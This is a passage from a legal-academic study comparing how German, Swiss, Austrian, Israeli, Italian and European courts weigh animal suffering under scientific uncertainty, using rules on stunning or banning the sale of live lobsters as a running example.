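The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen's rating of the monkeys' suffering is less convincing. In its order, the court called the strain at least moderate, because an EU directive classes opening the skull that way, and said that the evidence did not establish severe strain. In its press release, *Erneuter Eilantrag auf Fortführung von Tierversuchen an der Universität Bremen* (2026), it said that the strain "cannot" be rated higher than moderate, which left the possibility of severe strain out of the comparison. But a court comparing possible mistakes ought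 to include harms that are possible but unproved, since those are the harms it would be responsible for if it were mistaken.

#### The Swiss rulings

In October 2009 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled against researchers in two cases about similar experiments on macaques in Zurich. The canton's veterinary office had approved the experiments, but the cantonal commission on animal experiments, which had a statutory right to appeal, challenged the permits. The court treated freedom of research and animal protection as equal in rank. It found the strain on the monkeys severe and saw no practical benefit for people in the near future. It also gave the monkeys' interests more weight because of their closeness to humans.

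The Swiss and German judges in the monkey research cases differed mainly in what they were willing to examine. The Zurich judges weighed the strain on the monkeys against what the research could be expected to achieve. The Bremen judges accepted a plausible account of the research's importance, which left them little to weigh against it.

The Swiss constitution also refers to the dignity of living beings, and the Animal Welfare Act defines an animal's dignity as its inherent worth. The 2009 rulings made clear that this is not the same as human dignity and can give way to weightier interests. Under the Act, people violate an animal's dignity if they cause it pain or fear without sufficient reason, but also if they humiliate it or use it excessively as a mere instrument.

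Some of these wrongs do not depend on whether the animal feels anything. A court could find that a chef had treated a lobster as a mere thing without knowing whether it suffered, which seems to avoid doubt about sentience. But dignity alone cannot explain why a lobster should get more protection than a lettuce, because the constitutional concept also covers plants. Switzerland has a specific rule for lobsters, in force since March 2018, that requires cooks to stun them before boiling. This is close to Rule A.

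### Chicks, pigs and geese

Hatcheries that breed laying hens used to kill male chicks soon after hatching because males lay no eggs and put on little meat. A German authority ordered a hatchery to stop. The owner, whose interest in continuing was purely economic, challenged the order in court.

Article 20a made the clearest difference in the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Untersagung des Tötens männlicher Küken* (2019). The Animal Protection Act had already required a "reasonable cause" for harming animals before the amendment. In light of the new state objective, the court held that the economic interest in hens bred to lay many eggs was not, on its own, a reasonable cause for killing male chicks from the same breeding lines. *Wirtschaftliches Interesse kein vernünftiger Grund für Kükentöten*, a statement by the animal-welfare commissioners of the German states, welcomed the court's further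 finding that where interests had been weighed to the animals' disadvantage before 2002, the result may now have to be different.

Even so, hatcheries could continue the killing for a time. They would soon be able to identify male embryos in the egg, and the judges accepted waiting for this technique as a reasonable cause. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the parliament's research service, the court wanted to spare hatcheries from converting twice, first to rear the males and shortly afterwards to test the eggs. Parliament banned the killing from the start of 2022.

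A transition period could soften Rule B, the ban on sales, for a lobster boat's owner in the same way, but Austria's Constitutional Court has set a limit on such periods. From 2023, a law banned new pig pens with fully slatted floors and no separate areas, but it let farmers use existing ones until the end of 2039. The government of the state of Burgenland challenged the delay, and the court struck it down in December 2023. The court found that the legislature had given too much weight to protecting farmers' investments and too little to animal protection, and that the delay was unfair to farmers who built new pens and had to meet the higher standard immediately.

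The human interest was again economic, but the Austrian judges were asked to strengthen protection. They held that a 17-year delay had no adequate justification, given that the constitution commits the state to animal protection, without saying that pigs had a right to better floors. The same reasoning would allow the boat owner a short transition, but would make one lasting until he retired hard to justify.

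In 2003 Israel's Supreme Court struck down regulations that let farmers force-feed geese for foie gras, although Israel has no constitutional clause about animals. Farmers pushed a tube down a goose's throat several times a day and forced in feed to enlarge the liver, and animal-protection groups challenged the regulations. An ordinary statute forbids torturing, abusing or being cruel to animals. In an earlier case, about a show in which a man wrestled an alligator, the court had held that cruelty depends on the purpose of an act and the means used. Two of the three judges in the foie gras case accepted that producing food is a legitimate purpose but found the suffering out of proportion to it. They gave the government until March 2005 to adjust. The third judge dissented, giving more weight to the farmers' livelihoods.

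This is a proportionality test inside the definition of cruelty, and it lets judges ask whether a practice harms animals too much. The butcher, the neuroscientist and the hatchery owner instead asked German judges whether the state had restricted people too much. The best result for animals in such a case is that the restriction survives. The monkeys in Zurich, the pigs in Austria and the geese in Israel did better largely because a public commission, a state government or a campaign group could go to court on their behalf. Constitutional status for animal protection was neither necessary nor sufficient for these results. An advocate for lobsters would gain more from a statute that lets someone sue on their behalf than from a constitutional amendment.

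### Lobsters on ice

The courts in these cases disagreed about the severity of the suffering, the effect of stunning and the value of what people wanted to do, but nobody seriously argued that sheep, chicks, macaques, pigs or geese feel nothing. Judges have considered whether the animals can feel in a handful of Italian cases about live lobsters and crabs.

Italian judges had little legislation to guide them. EU law classes live crustaceans simply as food (Zanini, 2025, *Quale spazio per la tutela del benessere dei crostacei destinati al consumo*), and Italy added animals to its constitution only in 2022. The judges relied on the criminal code, which punishes keeping animals in conditions that are incompatible with their nature and cause serious suffering. Mistreating animals out of cruelty or without necessity is a more serious offence under the code.

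The results varied. According to a press report on the website of SIVeMP Veneto, a veterinary association, a court in Vicenza found for a restaurant owner whose expert, a professor of animal husbandry, said that crustaceans do not process suffering. In 2015 a Turin court considered the case of a market trader who had displayed five live lobsters on ice. The judge dismissed it as too trivial to punish, partly because the practice was so common (Bacco, 2015, *Aragoste esposte sul ghiaccio prima della vendita al mercato*).

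A court in Florence was stricter, fining the manager of a restaurant in nearby Campi Bisenzio €5,000 for keeping live crustaceans in a cold room with their claws tied. The local police had visited in October 2012 after a complaint and told the staff to keep the animals properly. When the police returned in January, they found a live crab and a live lobster in the refrigerator.

The manager appealed to Italy's highest court. He argued that cold numbs lobsters, that importers lawfully keep them on ice for days when shipping them from America, and that nobody had shown that a few hours in a tank would reduce their suffering. He also complained that the trial judge had relied on considerations rather than proof.

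The Corte di Cassazione's *Sentenza n.30177* (2017) rejected the appeal. It stated that a court may rely on common experience to decide what makes familiar animals such as pets suffer, but must look to the natural sciences for other animals. It acknowledged that research had only recently led part of the scientific community to regard crustaceans as sentient, and that there was no earlier ruling on the subject.

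They approved the trial judge's reasoning without trying to settle the scientific dispute. The trial judge had relied on scientific literature submitted by an anti-vivisection group, a civil party in the case. The judge also reasoned that leading restaurants and large supermarkets kept these animals in oxygenated tanks at a suitable temperature, which suggested that the public already cared about their treatment. Finally, the judge considered it common sense that keeping them near freezing was contrary to their nature. The manager had not specifically challenged the scientific evidence or the claim that other businesses used tanks.

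This reasoning is thin for a criminal conviction. The trial judge thought that the animals came from warm water, although American lobsters live in the cold North Atlantic. The reasoning also relied on common sense, which the court's own rule reserves for familiar species. Much seems to have depended on who brought an expert. The restaurant owner in Vicenza brought one and won, while the manager in Campi Bisenzio did not answer the other side's scientific evidence and lost. Contrary evidence was available. Bacco mentions a 2005 study for the Norwegian government that concluded that lobsters feel no pain when cooked, and a 2013 study by Irish biologists that reached the opposite conclusion.

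The court also reduced the doubt by holding that the offence protects people's widespread sensitivity to animal suffering. It weighed the manager's wish to save money against a "(human) interest" in the animal's not suffering. That interest exists even if lobsters feel nothing, because it rests on the feelings of people who care about them, which are not in doubt. Campanaro (2017), in *Crustaceans as sentient beings and their mistreatment*, regards the ruling as an important advance for animals. However, the judges found that keeping crustaceans this way causes serious suffering without finding that they are sentient or explaining how the scientific doubt had been resolved.

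If the law protects human feelings about animals, an animal's protection depends on public sympathy. Bacco finds it problematic to use criminal law to protect mere feelings, and would rather define the protected interest as the relationship between people and animals. Under either approach, someone could make an animal suffer without breaking this law if nobody cared about the animal.

The court held that boiling crustaceans alive may be lawful because it is a recognised custom, and that the human interest in their not suffering gives way in this case. Custom did not justify keeping them on ice, since other businesses generally used more expensive and more considerate methods. But custom does not affect how much boiling hurts, and if the animals can suffer on ice, they can also suffer when boiled.

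The emphasis on what other businesses do also raises a question of fairness because, as Bacco points out, a small market trader may have neither the money nor the space for a tank. He prefers administrative rules suited to local conditions over a series of criminal judgments, and notes that Rome, Ferrara and other cities have already regulated how traders sell live crustaceans. Rule A has the same advantage, since a legislature can set a date, exempt or subsidise the smallest kitchens, and tell everyone in advance what to buy.

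The Italian argument could nevertheless eventually be used against boiling. The manager lost largely because better equipment existed and his competitors used it. If stunners became as common in restaurants as oxygenated tanks, a cook who boiled a lobster without stunning it could no longer rely so easily on custom, even if scientists still disagreed about whether the lobster felt anything.

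## The duty to protect enough

If a legislature considers Rule A and Rule B and passes neither, the boat owner and the fishmonger have no restriction to challenge, so proportionality review never begins. A government has to justify a ban on selling lobsters at four stages of review, but it does not have to justify doing nothing.

A precaution can be too weak as well as too strict, and the four-stage proportionality test does not rule out weak ones. A leaflet asking chefs to be considerate would pass all four stages, because it might help a little and burdens nobody. Birch uses a separate test of adequacy to rule out such measures. In German constitutional law, the prohibition of insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*) forbids a state with a duty to protect from doing too little.

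### The abortion judgments

Most constitutional rights forbid the state to do something, but a duty to protect requires it to act, often against harm that private people cause. In its *Judgment of 25 February 1975* (1975), the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that the state must actively protect developing life in the womb as well as refrain from interfering with it. The court struck down a 1974 reform that had largely lifted the punishment for abortion in the first twelve weeks.

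After reunification, Germany had to replace two abortion laws with one. East Germany had allowed abortion up to a time limit, and West Germany had allowed it only on certain grounds. In 1992 parliament passed a compromise under which an abortion was "not illegal" if a doctor performed it in the first twelve weeks and the woman had received counselling. Bavaria and 249 members of parliament challenged the law.

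The Bundesverfassungsgericht (1993) based the duty to protect on the constitutional command to respect and protect human dignity, and used the right to life to define what the state must protect. How much protection the state owes depends on how important the threatened interest is, how much it needs protecting and what other interests compete with it. The protection must be effective, and parliament must base it on a careful analysis of the facts and on tenable assessments.

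Applying this standard, the judges held that the law must treat abortion as wrong in principle throughout pregnancy. It could make exceptions where carrying the child to term would demand more of a woman than anyone could expect of her, as when her health was in grave danger or the pregnancy resulted from rape. In the early weeks, Parliament could also rely on counselling instead of punishment, but it could not declare an abortion after counselling lawful unless one of these exceptions applied.

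Nobody knew whether counselling would prevent more abortions than the threat of punishment. Criminal bans had not kept the numbers low, and experts disagreed about whether women would speak less openly to a counsellor if someone else then had to approve their reasons. The court accepted parliament's forecast as justifiable, but required parliament to monitor the results and improve the law if necessary.

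The status of the being in need of protection was in dispute, as it is with lobsters. The judges left open whether human life begins at fertilisation, because the law applied only from the embryo's implantation in the uterus. From then on, they reasoned, it is an individual with its own genetic identity, and it develops *as* a human being, not *into* one. They held that this was true however biologists, philosophers or theologians interpreted the stages of its development, and that the state owes it the same protection at every stage.

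The court thus settled the embryo's status by classifying it as human. It did not rely on a capacity to feel or estimate the probability that an embryo has interests. Because the reasoning depends on belonging to the human species, it is of little use to an advocate for lobsters.

### Why judges usually ask for less

The Bundesverfassungsgericht's climate ruling, *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), explains why the court reviews protection more loosely than restrictions. A right against interference forbids particular conduct, so the state must lift an unlawful restriction, whereas a duty to protect sets a goal and leaves the means open. For example, a state that had to spare lobsters a painful death could require stunning or a quick mechanical kill, license cooks, or ban sales. A judge who ordered one of these measures would be making a choice that belongs to the legislature.

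The court therefore finds a breach only in these situations:

1. The state has taken no precautionary measures at all.
2. Its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the required goal.
3. Its measures fall significantly short of that goal.

In 1993 the judges had applied a stricter test, holding that the duty to protect human life required more than a measure that was not entirely unsuitable or completely inadequate. They stressed the high constitutional rank of the interests on both sides and the fact that the unborn life ends if the woman decides not to continue the pregnancy. The strictness of the test thus depends on what is at stake, as it does when courts review restrictions.

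The claimants in the climate case included people from Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal. They challenged a 2019 Act that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. Many of them argued that the state had to aim to keep global warming below 1.5°C. The Act instead adopted the 2015 Paris Agreement's target of limiting warming to "well below" 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C.

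The court said that cutting emissions without aiming for climate neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable, because warming stops only at neutrality, and that adapting to climate change without trying to limit it would be completely inadequate. The Act did neither, and the court found no breach of the duty to protect. Two studies predicted that existing policies would cut emissions by only 51% or 52.2%, but the court said the government still had time to close the gap.

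The claimants from Germany won part of the case on another ground. The Act allowed such high emissions before 2030 that the cuts needed afterwards might severely restrict people's freedom. The court held that proportionality required parliament to spread the burden more fairly over time, and told it to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. Because this argument relied on future restrictions of people's freedom, it would not help lobsters, which have no constitutional freedoms.

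### The special duty of care

The court also examined the Act under Article 20a. Here it had to decide what parliament should do with an uncertain estimate.

A German advisory council on the environment had calculated that the country could emit 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, based on a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The Act allowed just over 6 gigatonnes by 2030, which left less than one for all later years. But the council had relied on very uncertain figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC put the remaining budget for the whole world at 420 gigatonnes from 2018 for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C. Uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower such a figure by 400 gigatonnes.

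The federal government argued that nobody could draw conclusions from numbers like these. The court disagreed, noting that the true budget could be smaller than the estimate as easily as larger. When scientists are uncertain about environmental causes and effects, Article 20a imposes a "special duty of care" on the legislature. Parliament must take account even of "mere indications pointing to the possibility of serious or irreversible impairments", as long as they are sufficiently reliable. The IPCC's estimates qualified because they were based on a broad review of the research, had gone through quality control and were presented with their uncertainties.

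The judges found that parliament had not breached this duty. Its plan would nearly exhaust the council's budget but not exceed it, and the estimate was too rough to use as an exact limit. They also found that Article 20a created no separate duty to investigate the facts or give reasons, at least in a case like this one. The special duty of care thus determines which evidence parliament may not ignore, but leaves it wide discretion over how to respond. A paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026) lists this duty of care as a separate limit on parliament's freedom in climate policy.

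### Whether the duty could cover lobsters

The first argument for extending the duty to animals that may be sentient comes from the text of Article 20a. It protects the natural foundations of life and animals in a single sentence, which mentions responsibility for future generations before either of them. If parliament must heed reliable signs of serious damage to the natural foundations of life, it seems odd that it could ignore such signs for animals.

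The court's reasons for giving the environment constitutional protection also apply to animals. The judges wrote that politicians think in election cycles and that future generations have no voice of their own in today's politics. Lobsters also have no political voice and will never have one.

The review by Birch's team also provides evidence to which the duty could apply. A German parliament that read it could hardly deny that it contains indications of possible serious suffering. The requirement that indications be "sufficiently reliable" would serve the same purpose as Birch's threshold for a sentience candidate, and would exclude sponges and yeast.

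German writers already read a duty to protect into the part of Article 20a that covers animals. Siegert (2022), in *Die Wirkweite des Staatsziels Tierschutz*, describes a duty to act against private people who harm animals more than necessary, if need be before the harm occurs. Lawmakers must also keep checking existing standards against current science. Siegert adds that the article has an untouchable core, an "ethical minimum" that includes the rule against causing animals pain, suffering or harm without a reasonable cause.

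The case against the extension starts from the court's own wording, which tied the special duty of care to causal relationships "of environmental relevance" and to responsibility for future generations. Siegert reports that some legal writers think this responsibility does not exist in the same way for animals. They use this view to argue that parliament may lower animal-protection standards in cases where it could not lower environmental ones. Much of the court's concern was also that today's emissions cannot be undone. Parliament can change a rule about boiling lobsters at any time, although the change would not help lobsters that had already been boiled. An advocate of the extension could answer that the court wrote "serious *or* irreversible", so serious suffering should be enough.

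A harder objection, which also arises over precaution in EU law, is that floods and heat can undoubtedly harm people, whereas it is uncertain whether lobsters can be harmed at all. The court has never held that the special duty of care covers doubt about whether a being is sentient. Extending the duty to such cases would be new but reasonable, because it is meant to stop parliament from using uncertainty as an excuse to ignore serious warnings.

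No court or scholar appears to have made the link. Siegert discusses the climate order in connection with individual rights. *Verfassungskonforme Schweinehaltung* (Heintzen, Krieger and Buser 2025), a model exam answer about rules for keeping pigs, examines Article 20a without using the special duty of care. It cites the nearest thing to a precedent, a 1999 ruling on caged hens in which the Constitutional Court noted scientific doubt about how some species feel pain. The Court used that doubt to explain why a ministry could regulate the details more flexibly than parliament, and did not derive a duty to act from it. Proposals to extend the climate order have concerned other environmental fields (Kotulla 2022), and the environmental organisation BUND (2025) has backed a constitutional complaint about biodiversity loss.

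Even if the duty covered lobsters, somebody would have to enforce it. As Lang points out, Article 20a alone gives individuals no right to climate legislation, even after the 2021 order, and the same is true of animal protection. A state government can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law without claiming a violation of its own rights, as Bavaria did over abortion and Berlin did over pig-keeping in 2019. But Heintzen and his co-authors note that lawyers disagree about whether this procedure is available when there is no rule to review. A weak stunning rule might therefore be easier to challenge than the lack of one.

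### Between too little and too much

When a duty to protect applies, a measure has to satisfy both limits. Suppose that Germany had such a duty towards lobsters, and that judges regarded the evidence of sentience as plausible. The likely results would be these:

| Measure | Does it protect too little? | Does it restrict too much? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Yes, there is no precaution at all | No |
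| Leaflet for chefs | Probably, as completely inadequate | No |
| Rule A (stunning) | Probably not | No |
| Rule A plus a quick mechanical kill | No | Probably not |
| Rule B (ban on sales) | No | Probably, for people who lose their trade |

Parliament could choose either version of the stunning requirement, and a court should accept its choice even if the judges would have preferred the other. An advocate could not use the duty to protect to make the mechanical kill compulsory merely because it is safer for the animal, nor could the boat owner use proportionality to overturn the stunning requirement merely because he doubts that lobsters feel.

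The range could also be empty. Suppose researchers proved that stunners only paralyse lobsters, and that no cook could kill one quickly enough by hand. Only a ban would spare the animals a painful death. If the constitution required parliament to spare them regardless of the consequences, but also protected the boat owner from losing his livelihood on uncertain evidence, parliament would violate the constitution whether or not it passed the ban.

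The Constitutional Court faced a similar problem in 1993. It said that no compromise could fully protect both sides, because an abortion always ends the unborn life. It avoided a contradiction by considering the woman's rights when it decided how much protection was sufficient. Where continuing the pregnancy would ask too much of her, the state did not have to forbid an abortion, and in some cases was not allowed to. But it still had to offer her advice and practical help. If courts define sufficient protection in this way, the minimum falls as the burden on other people rises, so the range should rarely be empty. However, "enough" may then be much less than the protected being needs. In the example of the useless stunners, the state's duty to lobsters might require only that it fund research into better stunners.

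In climate policy, the court left parliament a very wide range of choices. It would have accepted a stricter target than the one parliament chose, and it accepted the existing one despite serious doubts about whether Germany would meet it. Scientific uncertainty helped parliament, because the judges could not say with confidence how little protection would be too little. If they are equally cautious about saying how much would be too much, parliament can do almost anything about a poorly understood problem. Alexy's epistemic law makes the upper limit firmer, however, because it requires reliable premises for a severe restriction.

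Doubt about sentience can lower both limits. It makes Rule B harder to justify, and it may remove the minimum if judges require proof of sentience first. The permitted range would then run from doing nothing to requiring stunning. The special duty of care could keep the minimum above zero, but probably not far above it. Parliament would have to take the evidence on lobsters seriously, but could still decide that a rule weaker than Rule A was enough.

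## When courts defer on disputed facts and morals

When German judges let parliament choose a weak rule, they defer to another branch of their own state. The European Court of Human Rights supervises 46 states, so it must decide how far to trust a whole country, including the judgement of its courts. The discretion it allows each country is called the margin of appreciation. The court has applied this doctrine in a dispute about animal suffering and in a case about who has a right to life.

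### Where the margin comes from

The doctrine began in the 1950s with complaints about emergency powers, including a Greek complaint about British rule in Cyprus. Its best-known statement is in the European Court of Human Rights' *Handyside case* (1976). English courts had convicted Richard Handyside, a London publisher, under the obscenity laws over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with a section on sex. Publishers in other European countries sold the book freely. Handyside complained that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, and the European Court ruled against him.

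The case summary *Freedom of Expression is Fundamental to Society* reproduces the court's main reasons. The judges found no "uniform European conception of morals", because views differed from place to place and were changing fast. They thought national authorities, through "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", could usually judge what morals required better than an international court could.

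Local knowledge gives courts a reason to defer to a national parliament on the moral question of how much a lobster matters, but not on the factual question of what it feels. People disagree about the moral question, and a parliament may know best what its citizens think and what its restaurants can afford. But what a lobster feels when it is boiled doesn't depend on which country it is in, and no national parliament has special knowledge of it.

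Reed mentions several factors that affect the width of the margin: the nature of the right, its importance to the person, the activity involved, the extent of the interference and the state's justification. The margin is fairly narrow when a state restricts political debate, and much wider for economic policy and national security. The court also considers whether European states agree, since a state that departs from a common standard has more to explain. It allows a wider margin when a state's parliament and courts considered the right carefully before restricting it.

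If a fishmonger challenged Rule A, the stunning requirement, in Strasbourg, the court would give the state a wide margin of appreciation because his loss is economic, European states have no common rule on lobsters, and the moral question is controversial.

A national court already knows its own country, so it needs other reasons to defer. According to Reed, British judges consider how competent a public authority is to decide the matter compared with the court, and whether the constitution gives the authority that responsibility. A ministry with scientific staff may know more than a judge about animal stunners, and an elected parliament has a better claim to settle a moral dispute. The German court's three levels of factual review also concern how far judges defer to parliament.

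British judges once confused the two kinds of deference. In *Re G*, a case about a rule that stopped unmarried couples from adopting, most of the judges thought they could find a breach of Convention rights even where Strasbourg would leave the matter to Britain. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Elan-Cane* (2021), a case about passports without a gender marker, because finding such breaches would encroach on Parliament's sovereignty. A court that applies its own country's constitution, as Germany's Constitutional Court does, can still strike down a law that Strasbourg would allow. A government that wins in Strasbourg has shown only that its law is within the range open to European states.

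### The Belgian law on religious slaughter

In 2017 the parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, ended an exemption that had let religious slaughterers kill animals without stunning them. Wallonia, the French-speaking region, did the same in 2018. As a concession, both regions require stunning for religious slaughter to be reversible and not to kill the animal.

The main method is electronarcosis, in which an electric current makes the animal unconscious. If nobody cuts its throat, it soon wakes up unharmed. The technique was not ready for cattle, so for the time being slaughterers could instead stun them immediately after the cut.

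The Flemish legislators relied on a 2004 opinion of the European Food Safety Authority, which advised that animals should always be stunned before slaughter because cutting them while they are conscious causes serious welfare problems. A Belgian advisory board had given similar advice in 2010. The legislators also cited research finding that stunned animals still bleed out, as both Jewish and Muslim ritual require.

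Muslim organisations and Jewish and Muslim believers challenged the laws, arguing that their religions forbid any stunning, even if it is reversible. The Muslim applicants also argued that the studies contained errors and assumptions, and that stunning itself causes serious suffering.

### The ruling in Luxembourg

Belgium's Constitutional Court first asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU law allowed the Flemish decree. An EU regulation requires stunning before slaughter. It exempts religious slaughter but lets member states adopt stricter rules for it. In the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-336/19* (2020), the court's adviser, Gerard Hogan, concluded that a state could not use this permission to override the exemption. Joe Wills explains in *Case Comment* (2021) that Hogan would have allowed stricter controls on slaughter without stunning, such as requiring a vet to be present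 throughout.

The judges disagreed with him. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-336/19* (2020), they accepted that the decree restricted freedom of religion. They held that it left the essence of that freedom intact, because it changed one aspect of ritual slaughter and did not forbid the ritual. They then went through the stages of proportionality:

1. Legitimate aim: animal welfare is an objective of general interest that the EU recognises.
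2. Suitability: reversible stunning is an appropriate way to promote it.
3. Necessity: scientists agree that stunning beforehand is the best way to reduce suffering at slaughter. Member states also have broad discretion, because they disagree about how to reconcile animal welfare with religious freedom.
4. Balancing: the legislature had relied on research and chosen an up-to-date method, society increasingly cares about animals, and believers could still buy imported meat from animals killed without stunning.

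At the necessity stage, the court largely deferred to Flanders and did not examine for itself how much suffering a milder rule, such as Hogan's vet, would have prevented. It had a scientific consensus about which method was best for the animals, but this does not show how much worse the alternatives were.

Imports eased the burden on believers, but they also limited what the decree did for animals. If Flemish believers buy meat from animals that were conscious when slaughtered in another country, those animals suffer there instead of in Flanders. EU law did not let Flanders block such meat from other member states. A government defending Rule B, the ban on selling crabs and lobsters, could not use the argument about imports, since a ban on sales also removes imported lobsters from the shops.

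Wills regards the ruling as important because the court accepted that animal welfare can justify limiting a fundamental right, and can do so more easily now than in the past. The judges reached the second conclusion by treating the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as a "living instrument", which courts interpret in light of present-day conditions.

The court also rejected a complaint that the EU regulation discriminated against religious slaughter because it did not cover hunting and recreational fishing. The judges observed that nobody can hunt an animal that is already stunned. They also held that the EU could treat farmed fish separately because the scientific opinions were insufficient and the economic effects needed more study.

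The point about fish is the most relevant to lobsters. The legislature justified its strict rule for sheep partly by the good evidence about stunning them, and its lack of a comparable rule for fish partly by the poor evidence. If judges defer in both cases, the animals that scientists have studied least are left with the least protection.

### The ruling in Strasbourg

After the Belgian Constitutional Court upheld both decrees, the believers took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Case of Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024), the court ruled unanimously for Belgium, but its judges had more difficulty with the decrees' aim than the judges of the EU Court of Justice had.

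The European Convention on Human Rights lists the only purposes for which a state may restrict religious practice, and animal welfare is not one of them. The applicants argued that every purpose on the list concerned people. They feared that if the court counted animal welfare as part of "public morals", people who cared about animals could impose their views on a religious minority.

The court replied that public morals cover more than how people treat each other. In 2009 it had accepted that a British ban on fox hunting served to protect morals. It added that ideas of morality change, and that judges may consider such changes when they assess the reasons for limiting a right and when they interpret the right itself. It therefore accepted animal welfare as part of public morals.

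This solution largely avoids the question of sentience. The fox hunting ban and the Belgian decrees protected animals that almost everyone believes can suffer, but the court's reasoning depends on what people value. A government could defend Rule A by showing that its citizens think it is wrong to boil lobsters alive, even if scientists still disagreed about whether lobsters feel. Like the Italian ruling on lobsters kept on ice, this reasoning makes an animal's protection depend on public sympathy.

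The Strasbourg judges relied partly on the votes for the decrees as evidence of Belgian morals. The Flemish parliament had passed its decree by 88 votes to none, with one abstention, and the Walloon parliament had passed its own by 66 to none, with three abstentions. Relying on these votes comes close to treating a law's passage as a justification for it. A large majority is some evidence of what a society values, but minorities also need human-rights courts to protect them from large majorities.

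#### How much Strasbourg left to Belgium

The court held that Belgium's margin could not be narrow. The case concerned relations between the state and religion, and European countries had no clear consensus on slaughter, although they were gradually moving towards more protection for animals.

The Strasbourg court's evidence for that movement was weak. The judges took their list of countries with similar laws mainly from the Flemish parliament's own papers. The list wrongly includes the United Kingdom, which allows religious slaughter without stunning. The Belgian government told the court that only eight EU states still permitted the practice, but the European Commission had told the judges in Luxembourg that most did. The Strasbourg judges did not try to reconcile the two claims. Consensus among states can widen or narrow a state's margin, so a court that relies on it should at least count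 carefully how many states have such laws.

The judges relied above all on the quality of the decision-making. Belgian politicians had debated the issue since 1995. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, had warned in 2006 and 2017 that earlier proposals restricted religion disproportionately. Before the Flemish decree, an independent intermediary consulted religious bodies, animal-welfare campaigners and the meat industry, and then recommended reversible stunning. Both parliaments explained why they thought the restriction proportionate, and two courts had already reviewed the issue in detail.

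On the facts, the Strasbourg court accepted the scientific consensus that stunning animals before slaughter is the best way to reduce their suffering, and saw "no serious reason" to question it. It also accepted the parliaments' conclusion that no milder measure would reduce suffering enough. The applicants had not shown that meat from unstunned animals had become harder to obtain.

By then the claim about stunning had passed from the food safety authority to the parliaments and through three courts. None of the courts reported testing the underlying studies itself. This did little harm in a case about sheep and cattle, where the claim had strong scientific support. It would be riskier with crustaceans, because if a parliament declared that electrical stunning makes lobsters unconscious and each court deferred to the one before, a claim based on a few recordings could come to look well tested.

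Three of the seven judges objected to part of the reasoning. The majority had written that a restriction on religion is proportionate only if no less intrusive measure can achieve the aim. Judge Koskelo, joined by Judge Kūris, replied that this contradicted the court's case law on general legislation, under which the judges ask only whether the legislature stayed within its margin. Judge Yüksel agreed and wanted the court to pay more attention to how the interests were balanced. She worried that looking for the least intrusive measure would draw the court into deciding which forms of slaughter are halal or kosher "enough".

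Under the majority's wording, a lobster-boat owner who challenged Rule B could point to stunning as a milder alternative and ask the state to explain why it was inadequate. Under Koskelo's wording, the existence of a milder rule would not be enough to defeat the ban.

The court also stressed that it had decided only whether Belgium could require stunning, not whether the Convention obliged it to. Brussels, the third Belgian region, still allowed slaughter without stunning, and the court accepted this difference as part of Belgian federalism. A wide margin can therefore allow one region to have a strict rule while its neighbour has none.

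Wills supports the Luxembourg ruling but is uneasy about the politics behind such laws. He suspects that the interest in religious slaughter is not always about animals, given how much other animal suffering Europe tolerates. He notes that both European courts have upheld restrictions on religious dress that mainly affected Muslims and other minorities. A court that reviews procedure may not detect this kind of motive, because a prejudiced parliament can still consult widely.

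### When the doubt is about who counts

In the Belgian cases, everyone agreed that sheep can suffer and that believers have rights. *Vo v. France* (2004) is closer to the problem of sentience, because the Strasbourg judges had to consider whether the being that had died was someone the Convention protects.

Thi-Nho Vo was about six months pregnant when she went to a hospital in Lyon for a check-up in 1991. A doctor confused her with another patient of the same surname who had come to have a contraceptive coil removed. He tried to remove a coil from Vo and pierced the amniotic sac, causing her to lose a pregnancy she had wanted to continue. France's highest criminal court held that unintentional homicide did not cover an unborn child. Vo argued before the European Court of Human Rights that France had therefore failed to protect the right to life.

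The Convention protects "everyone's" right to life but does not define "everyone". The court found no European consensus on the scientific or legal definition of when life begins. States agreed, at most, that an embryo or foetus belongs to the human race and deserves some protection in the name of human dignity. The judges left each state to decide, within its margin of appreciation, when the right to life begins. They added that it was neither desirable nor possible at that time to decide in the abstract whether an unborn child is a person under the Convention.

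They then reasoned that even if the right to life did apply, France would not have to prosecute an unintentional killing, because Vo could have sued the hospital for damages. They found no violation by 14 votes to three.

A court could use the same method for lobsters. It would assume, without deciding, that lobsters are sentient, and ask whether the existing law would then be good enough. If the law already required cooks to stun lobsters, the court might find it adequate and would not have to settle the scientific dispute. But the method works only when the existing law passes. If a state had no rule at all, the assumption would probably lead the court to find that the state had done too little, and the judges would then have to ask whether the assumption was true.

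The separate opinions in *Vo* show the problem with deferring on status. Judge Ress, who dissented, accepted that states may have discretion over how they protect life, but not over whether the right applies. If a state can decide who has rights against it, it can escape its duties to a being by deciding that the being has no rights. Judge Costa agreed with the result but argued that judges can define legal terms despite disagreement in ethics, since doing so is part of their job.

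Ress's distinction applies well to a being that a legal text may already protect. It would matter if a constitution gave rights to "all sentient beings" and a government claimed that lobsters were not included. It has less force under the Convention as it stands, because nobody seriously argues that "everyone" includes lobsters.

*Vo* also differs from the lobster case because the judges knew a great deal about how a foetus develops, and the dispute was mainly about which stage should count in law. Even if the law adopted sentience as the test for lobsters, people would still not know whether lobsters are sentient. More research could narrow that doubt, so a court has less reason to treat the question as a permanent matter of national choice.

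### Deference and beings without a vote

A court that ruled on whether lobsters are sentient would have to choose between scientists whose work it could not judge well. It might also commit the law to an answer that later research overturned. A legislature can commission a review, as the British government did, and change the law when the evidence changes. Elected politicians also have a better claim than judges to make the value judgement in Birch's threshold.

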